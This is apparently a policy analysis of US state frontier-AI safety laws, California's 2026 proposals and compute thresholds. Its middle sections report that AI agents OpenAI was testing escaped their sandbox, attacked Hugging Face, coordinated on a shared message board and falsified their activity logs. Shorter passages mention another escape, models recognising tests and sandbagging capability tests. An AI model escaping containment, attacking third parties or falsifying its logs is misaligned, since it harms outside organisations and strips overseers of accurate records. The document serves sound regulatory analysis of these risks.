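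The company must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as death or bodily injury after someone steals or tampers with the model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A computer break-in that injures nobody can therefore go unreported. This became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

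The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.05 percent of a year's revenue for the company in the example. Only large developers face this penalty. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must also publish a basic release report and report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation. It prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

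### What the last amendments removed

By September 2025, SB 53 lacked many of SB 1047's provisions. It had no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no requirement to be able to shut one down, no duties for cloud providers, and no penalties tied to the cost of training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the amended bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

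The amendments of 5 September narrowed the bill further by removing a requirement for independent audits and weakening the rule on internal use. The July version, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, would have required companies to assess the risks of models they used internally and publish the assessments, which no major developer was doing. The final law replaced this with the confidential summary. The amendments also added the revenue test. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defines large developers by computing power alone, so a start-up with little revenue and a very large training run would have had all the duties.

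The internal-use change was probably the most important of these for regulating development. The July text would have let researchers and journalists see the company's view of the risks before release. Now only state officials with a specific need to know can read even the summary.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The original version was closer to SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the original RAISE Act banned developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and SB 53 had no such ban.

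The act no longer appears to include this ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to model it on California's law. The main remaining differences, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), concern reporting and enforcement. New York requires developers to register with the state and to report incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, the same deadline as in SB 1047. Repeat violations can cost $3 million. New York regulators can also write detailed rules, whereas in California a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

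In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which includes the audit requirement that California had dropped. The state's House had passed the bill unanimously. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* identifies it as the first law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the audits start in 2028, two years later than those in SB 1047 would have. They check whether a company complies with the law, so they could reveal that it had skipped a test it had promised to run, but they are less useful if it never promised the test.

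The table compares the vetoed bill with the three laws.

| Duty | Stage the duty concerns | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down before training it | Building | Yes | No | No | No |
| Publish a safety framework or protocol | Building and use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report on each released model | Release | No, but a compliance statement to the Attorney General | Yes | Yes | Yes |
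| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Release and internal use | Yes | No | Apparently dropped | No |
| Report serious incidents | Any | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Undergo an annual independent audit | Any | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |

These laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever the company is based. In practice they cover every major developer, and Mondaq calls them a de facto national framework. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance document designed to fit all three laws. This support makes compliance more likely, but it also suggests the laws mostly require what OpenAI was willing to do.

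Only a few models now exceed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some Claude models fall below the threshold, which raises the question of whether it is set at the right level.

### Whether these laws regulate development

A company comes under these laws by training a large model, so every duty in the table belongs in the row for triggers in training on the trigger-and-duty grid. Few of the duties limit how a company builds a model, although it is natural to call the laws regulation of AI development. SB 1047's security and shutdown duties clearly limited development. SB 53's release report and internal-use summaries concern how a company uses or offers a model it has already trained. Its framework covers both building and use, because it must describe how the company protects unreleased weights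 and how it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively.

Nothing in the table belongs in the row for triggers in deployment, where Newsom's veto message had implied that the rules should go.

Suppose the company in the earlier example finds in testing that its new model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen. Under SB 1047, it could not have released the model or used it for ordinary work until it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level. Under SB 53, it has to follow its own framework. If it committed in the framework to withholding such a model, releasing it is a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework allows release with monitoring, the company can release the model as long as it summarises the test results honestly. It can also change the framework first, and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

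SB 53 therefore limits development only as far as developers limit it themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a large company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and the law would not prevent it. The group, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, preferred the RAISE Act because it required reasonable safety protocols. A month later, New York's governor signed the act with the agreement to rewrite it.

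Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent". This slightly understates the law, because a developer can be fined for breaking a published commitment. Before SB 53, a company could quietly ignore its own safety policy. Now it must follow the policy or publicly explain any changes, and having to explain them may discourage it from making them. But a developer also has a reason to promise less, since it can be fined only for breaking promises it has made.

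Supporters consider disclosure a sensible place to start. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's review of all three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up and that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve other authors, gives a fuller version of the argument. Governments that act too early may entrench bad rules, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and the state checks what they claim. (One of the authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the office that receives the reports.)

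So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It gives no state office the right to test a model, and it requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but not to undergo an audit. Ziosi and her colleagues acknowledge that California needs stronger means of evaluating models and better information about serious incidents. They also list basic choices that will shape how the law works, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The state's first public summary of those reports is not due until 2027, so outsiders still have little evidence on whether the system works.

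California's most prominent case against a developer also relies mainly on other laws. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, his two main claims were unfair competition and public nuisance (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Tess Vartanian, a legal fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that both claims rest on untested arguments. She also thinks that lawsuits come too late and that the state needs rules on how companies test their models.

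### California's proposals of November 2026

Newsom now supports much of what he vetoed in SB 1047. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, he ordered state agencies to draw up stronger safety rules, including the bill's "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also told them to speed up the implementation of two newly signed laws on auditing. Neither law requires developers to be audited (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 lets the state accredit independent auditors whom developers may choose to hire, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029.

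The agencies' recommendations, published in November, go well beyond either law. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set minimum safety standards, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. This would remove the main weakness of SB 53, which is that companies choose their own standards. The state could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work. A cap would be a structural rule on the pace of development, which neither SB 1047 nor any of the three state laws contains.

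The proposed shutdown power is stronger than the one in SB 1047, which required developers to be able to switch their models off but left the state to ask a court for an order. Under the proposal, officials could order a shutdown themselves if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. California could therefore block a model even if the developer had never released it.

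Other proposals would fill specific gaps in SB 53. They would require companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The recommendations also address auditors' dependence on the companies that hire them, a problem Illinois will face in 2028. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The report suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, and that the state license auditors so it can withdraw the licence of any that is not independent enough.

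None of this has legal force yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, but Newsom is about to leave office, so the bills would probably need the signature of his successor, Xavier Becerra. The federal government may also resist. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force already targets California's AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

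## The Hugging Face break-in, which happened before any release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. At least one of the models involved was unreleased, so the attack shows how well the European and Californian laws deal with harm that a model causes during development.

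### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and entered part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, apparently to look for the test answers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the environment or attack another company.

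OpenAI's models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July, according to a Hugging Face figure cited in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Another was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*.

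OpenAI then let two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. METR found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 of them had joined the attack, Mission Local reports. The agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs.

The investigators could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the problem. As a result, the public knows far more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's managers knew at the time.

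### Why OpenAI did not have to report it to California

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, who runs the office's homeland security division, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He did not specify which threshold in the remarks Mission Local quotes. He could have meant the compute threshold for a frontier model, which is 10^26 operations, or the severity the law requires of an incident.

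The severity requirement is enough to explain the outcome. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these harms. It is less clear whether the break-in falls under the fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring.

KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that seems too broad. The exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and an agent that falsifies its logs is arguably deceiving its developer. For the incident to be reportable, however, the deception would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

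Whether it did is debatable. The agents seem to have been trying to get test answers, which suggests a low risk of mass harm. But hundreds of agents hid their activity while they attacked an outside company, which is close to the loss of control the law is supposed to detect. Snow testified 16 days before METR published its report, so he may not have known about the falsified logs. A spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This suggests the office based its decision on the type of incident, not the size of the models.

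Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, raised the compute threshold as a possible second obstacle. She said that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. But she then called the law's definition of harm a "secondary problem", so she probably meant the thresholds that determine whether the law covers a developer.

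Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, seems to have understood her that way. She asked in reply whether the compute threshold should be lower, since less capable models were also doing dangerous things. If the models in the attack were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53's incident rules would not have applied to them. But a lower threshold alone would not have made the attack reportable, because the severity requirement would still have excluded it unless the deception category applied.

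SB 53 covers incidents that happen before release. The state's incident form must include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model, according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack. Large developers must also assess the risk that a model will evade oversight while the company uses it internally. OpenAI's summaries of these assessments are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the company had warned the state of anything like the July attack.

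The law therefore applied at the right stage but set its harm threshold too high. Bauer-Kahan said its definition left "gaping holes", because a very significant cyberattack could cause less than a billion dollars in damage and the state might learn nothing about it.

State senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is probably right that it would have given the state more ways to respond, including a court order and an annual audit. But the bill's ban on using a dangerous model exempted training and reasonably evaluating the model, and OpenAI was evaluating its models when they escaped. The state would have had to argue that testing them in a flawed environment with the filters off was unreasonable, or that OpenAI had breached the bill's separate security duties.

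### Why the European Union's rules applied

OpenAI reported the attack to the European Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the AI Act made the incident reportable but might not cover future incidents.

It probably matters that the attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and a prototype that was not. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. If a prototype that nobody intends to sell carried out the next attack alone, its developer could argue that the Act's research exemption applied and that it had no duty to report the attack.

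So a company based in San Francisco had to notify the EU but not California. A year earlier, OpenAI had asked California in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European rules were more demanding for this incident, but under OpenAI's proposal California would still have received no report of its own. In July, the Commission also could not yet fine a company that failed to comply.

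### Why release rules could not have prevented it

OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype, so SB 53 would never have required a release report on it. A report on GPT-5.6 Sol could have described how the model behaved with its usual safeguards, but the test took place under different conditions.

John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the August hearing that the evaluations ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity in products. The company could not have measured the models' full hacking ability with the classifiers on. A law that required excellent safeguards for customers would therefore not have affected this test, and OpenAI could have complied with it in every product while its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

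After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems. Guru said the safeguards on Anthropic's public models would have blocked this.

Governments could instead regulate how companies test their models. This would be a structural rule that applies even to models a company never releases. Bauer-Kahan asked the two companies whether best practice was now to keep models off the internet during some tests.

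A simple ban on internet access might not have prevented either company's incidents, because both companies could have broken it without realizing it. OpenAI believed its environment was isolated. Anthropic had told its model that it had no internet access, but the outside partner running the test had left the connection open.

A ban would also make some tests less realistic. Guru said that Anthropic tests models in simulated networks but sometimes wants them to work with real software from the internet, for example to find flaws that developers need to fix. Anthropic is running only tests without open internet access while it builds better monitoring.

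Lindsay argued that the attack calls for "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing". This argument suits a company that wants to continue its research, but it is largely right. A developer that stopped testing for dangerous abilities would release its model knowing less about what it could do. A good rule would let the tests continue but require the developer to contain the models, monitor them, and stop them quickly if they leave the test environment.

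### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to add such requirements to SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company's global affairs team wanted developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models getting around a company's internal controls.

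These changes would address the July attack much more directly than a lower compute threshold would. The duty to monitor would apply during the test, whether or not anybody had died. It would also help companies notice incidents. Reporting deadlines can't solve that problem, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

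OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident is still narrow, because it requires both a breach of someone else's security and a threat to confidential information. An agent that damaged a public website without reading anything secret might not qualify. KQED describes a separate incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. That might not qualify either, unless it also involved an attack on someone's security. The definition fits the incident OpenAI had just experienced better than it fits the range of incidents regulators should expect.

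Several news outlets called the request a reversal. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI once opposed the law and was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to it. Diario TI is more cautious, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom did not mention SB 53 by name. The letter asked for state rules to match federal and international ones and warned about the cost of differing rules. OpenAI's position has clearly moved towards stricter state law, but the letter alone does not show formal opposition to SB 53.

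OpenAI may also benefit commercially. The company has said its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and need a meaningful amount of computing power. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thinks large companies can absorb such costs more easily than their competitors.

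This is a better reason to write the amendment carefully than to reject it. SB 53 already reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues, and legislators could do the same with monitoring. The disadvantage is that a small company's agents can also break into other people's systems.

### What the November proposals would change

In *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom's expert group went further than OpenAI. The group's four members included Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studies how to regulate AI.

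The proposals most relevant to the July attack are the state's minimum safety standards and independent testing before release. Developers would also need independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, according to Random Length News. If the standards covered test environments, an outside expert could check one before a company put a dangerous model into it, and OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of whether its isolation was good enough.

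More independent testing could also create new risks. Anthropic's models reached the internet because an outside partner had set up a test incorrectly. If several organisations must test every advanced model, each needs a secure environment, and some may have less experience with security than the developer. The standards should therefore apply to testers too.

The group proposes a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, but the deadline would matter little unless legislators also adopt its proposal to make more kinds of incident reportable. SB 53's definition did not cover the July attack, so no deadline applied to it. The group's report deals only with catastrophic risk, and if legislators keep 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage as the standard for most incidents, a similar attack could go unreported again.

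The proposed power to order an emergency shutdown would probably not have helped in July. The attack was over by 13 July, and OpenAI did not acknowledge its role until eight days later, so state officials would not have known whom to order to stop. According to CalMatters, the power is also meant for companies that refuse to contain a dangerous system, but Lindsay said OpenAI stopped the tests and deactivated the prototype once it discovered what had happened. A shutdown order would be more useful against a company that knew its agents were attacking others and kept running them.

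Limits on recursive self-improvement would not have applied either, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, not using them to design a successor. But rules that start at release would miss the risks of both activities, since a company can also automate its own research with a model it never sells. Automating research could also require giving agents wide access to the company's computers, and in July the agents being tested compromised some of OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. Ziosi and her colleagues consider self-improvement a new challenge that California will have to address beyond SB 53.

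The proposed disclosure of how much computing power companies use to automate AI development should probably come before any limit, since officials can hardly set a sensible limit without knowing how much of this work companies already do. Disclosure would also be easier to enforce, although the state would need some way to check the figures.

The group's less prominent proposal to extend legal whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees might have been more useful in July. METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine how OpenAI managed the incident, so people who had worked at the company could be among the few sources on what it knew in May and June.

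Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Until then, California has to rely on laws that weren't written for AI.

### Whether general liability law fills the gap

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, two days before the expert group published its proposals. He argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which generally means an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or other shared rights. He also argues that the company violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices.

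Bonta's case depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. His office calls it "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. He says the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

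OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be targeting only OpenAI for a problem that all the leading laboratories had found. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would continue to work with the Attorney General (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The fact that other laboratories have the same problem may help Bonta, because a risk that every major developer recognises is easier to foresee. OpenAI could argue in response that it followed normal industry practice and that nobody yet knew how to contain such capable agents, though a shared problem does not show that OpenAI took enough care. The court may have to decide what a careful developer would have done in a field with few established standards.

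Unlike SB 53, the two laws have no compute threshold, do not depend on release, and do not require 50 casualties, so Bonta can challenge the way OpenAI tests its models even though Snow's office found nothing to report. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he wants the court to impose civil penalties and order OpenAI to change its business practices. Such an order could set standing conditions for OpenAI's tests, much as a structural rule would, but it would bind only OpenAI.

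A lawsuit can also produce evidence the investigators did not seek. Members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI with little success. If the case goes ahead, Bonta can ask the court to order the company to hand over documents, including any that show how managers responded to the warning signs in May.

Criminal law fits the attack less well. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that if a foreign state had intentionally done the same thing, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But intent is central to that kind of offence, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. Bauer-Kahan asked at the August hearing who should be liable when a model carries out an attack without a human attacker, but neither company's witness gave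 her an answer.

Lawsuits are a poor substitute for safety rules, even if Bonta wins. He filed the case four months after the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, but the victim of a worse attack might not be able to, and a later penalty would do little for people already injured. Other developers might eventually learn from a court's decision what they must do, but they need to know before they run their next tests.

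Liability also depends on the state finding out what happened. Hugging Face and OpenAI voluntarily published accounts of the July attack, and OpenAI let outside researchers examine it. Those disclosures led Anthropic to search its own logs and find three incidents it had missed, but they also helped make OpenAI an obvious target for a lawsuit. A company that discovers a similar incident, and knows the victim has not traced it, now has a stronger reason to keep quiet. A broader reporting duty would reduce that incentive by making it illegal to hide the incident.

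## Claude models trained below the compute threshold

In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". California, New York and Illinois use the same figure to define a frontier model. In August, Anthropic's Kyla Guru had asked whether California's threshold should be lower. McCandlish's statement is a strong reason to think it should, because some of the most capable models available appear to fall outside the laws meant to cover them.

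### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish's statement came with an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, on how to measure AI progress. Kaplan gave the same figure and added that many of the models used far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. If the figure had covered only pretraining, reinforcement learning could still have pushed the models over the threshold.

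Neither man gave totals for individual models, explained how Anthropic counts operations, or offered an outside check, so others have had to guess which models were meant. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from chip prices and similar clues, replied to backslashN that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below 10^26. He thinks the stronger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could still be above it. Nesov had previously guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series, so if he is now right, a careful outsider overestimated by a factor of at least three, and a regulator with only public information would do no better.

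The reported compute could also depend on how Anthropic counted operations. Nesov points out that Anthropic did not specify whether it meant 8-bit or 16-bit operations. Chips usually perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast, so converting them into their 16-bit equivalent would cut the reported number by about half. Nesov also speculates that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5, whose compute would not count toward Opus 4.8's total under the European Commission's guidelines.

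Anthropic has an interest in this debate. In November it was preparing what could be the largest public share offering ever, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and investors like to hear that a company can build leading models cheaply. It also proposes rules for its own industry, and *AI #173*, by the blogger thezvi, described the duties it suggested for developers in June as "not ambitious". But a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to announce that the main threshold misses its products, so Anthropic's statement that it does is probably true, though it may be incomplete.

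There is still reason to want an outside check. METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's public August risk report "overall understates" how much its development had accelerated. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. McCandlish agreed with many of the findings but defended withholding details that he called commercially sensitive and potentially useful to competitors.

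Anthropic made a similar disclosure in early 2025, when it told the business professor Ethan Mollick (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It also said that future models would be much bigger. Some may have been, but most of its 2026 models still did not reach the threshold.

SB 53 still covers a company that has trained just one model above the threshold, and Anthropic probably has if Nesov is right about Mythos. But the law requires release reports and incident reports only for frontier models. Anthropic could therefore release an Opus model below the threshold without a report, although it publishes system cards anyway. It also would not have to tell the state if that model broke into another company's systems. The European Union would presume that the same model poses systemic risk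 if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

The American threshold dates from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies had to report very large training runs, their security measures, the results of red-teaming, and what they had done about the problems they found. The order did not require them to test or protect their models, but Heim and Koessler argue that it pushed them to do so, since no company would want to tell the government that it had done neither.

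The order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genomes of viruses. It also covered large computing clusters, regardless of what their owners trained on them.

When Heim and Koessler wrote in mid-2024, no company had officially reported training a model with more than 10^26 operations. They put the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26. The European Union had set its threshold at the frontier, to make sure that every leading developer tested its models, while the United States had set its threshold above the frontier, where models might have abilities nobody had seen before. The US threshold of 10^26 therefore meant roughly "larger than anything yet built", and no one had shown that models become dangerous at that point.

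A threshold of this kind has to change over time, and the order told the Secretary of Commerce to update it regularly. Heim and Koessler recommended reviewing it at least every couple of months. President Trump revoked the order before anyone had much experience with it. The three states then adopted the number, but California left any change to its legislature, which made a provisional figure much harder to update.

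### Why regulators count compute

Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds rests on a chain of imperfect correlations. More compute reduces a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A model with lower loss tends to be more capable, and a more capable model tends to be more dangerous, because people can misuse it for worse purposes and will rely on it more.

They still prefer compute to the alternatives because it is available early, easy to calculate and hard to manipulate. A company that uses less compute with the same training method gets a worse model, whereas a company facing a capability test can train its model to do badly on the test without making it worse at anything else.

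Training runs that use more compute also cost more. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, and those for a run of 10^25 cost about $7 million, not counting staff or experiments. A high threshold therefore leaves out universities and small companies, with no need for a special exemption.

Other regulators use rough numbers in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its heaviest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although smaller platforms can also do harm. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, courts and regulators might also treat training compute as a sign of risk under existing law, even if no statute mentions a threshold.

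Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds by arguing that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in the largest models first. That may still be true within Anthropic, if Mythos and Fable used more compute than the Opus models. It is less clear that a model has to be trained with more than 10^26 operations to be at the frontier.

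Heim and Koessler answer many criticisms by saying that compute should only be a first filter. This works well against the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, because later tests can clear them. But thresholds can also miss dangerous models, and later tests don't fix that because the law never requires anyone to test a model below the threshold. McCandlish's disclosure is evidence of such misses, which are the more serious error for a law about catastrophes.

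### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds when she was head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that sells language models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She concludes that fixed thresholds are likely to fail.

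Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on her essay, notes that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on twenty times as much text as a 160-billion-parameter model takes the same compute to train. But Cohere also lists improvements that need little or no extra compute, such as removing duplicates from the training data and using better model designs.

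Post-training has turned out to be a bigger problem than defenders of thresholds expected. In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still thought it unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Kaplan's article includes figures that test this. He compared the pre-training loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. IT之家 reports these values for OpenAI's models:

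| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pre-training than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Loss also barely differed across three versions of Claude Sonnet, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. A regulator who followed Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training would have had little warning of these gains. The American state laws avoid that mistake by counting reinforcement learning.

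Capability is also an unreliable guide to risk. Cohere compares judging a model by its compute to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, when the danger depends on whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a loose live wire. Some of Anthropic's results suggest that larger models behave better. In its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the large Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so the larger models may only appear to behave better.

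Developers can also gain capability in ways that thresholds don't count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists extra computation at the time of use, such as having a model write many answers and choosing the best, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Distillation would be less of a risk if the state thoroughly regulated the larger model, because its developer would already have tested for most of the dangerous abilities that the small model could learn. But a company can also distil a competitor's model or a published one.

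Decentralised training would make it harder for outsiders to verify how much compute a developer has used, and outside verification is one of the main advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for compute. If a developer splits a run of 10^26 operations evenly among ten data centres with different owners, each owner sees only 10^25. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that proposals for data centres to check their customers' identities, including the one in SB 1047, also rely on compute thresholds to decide whom to check. The developer would still know the total and could still be required to report it.

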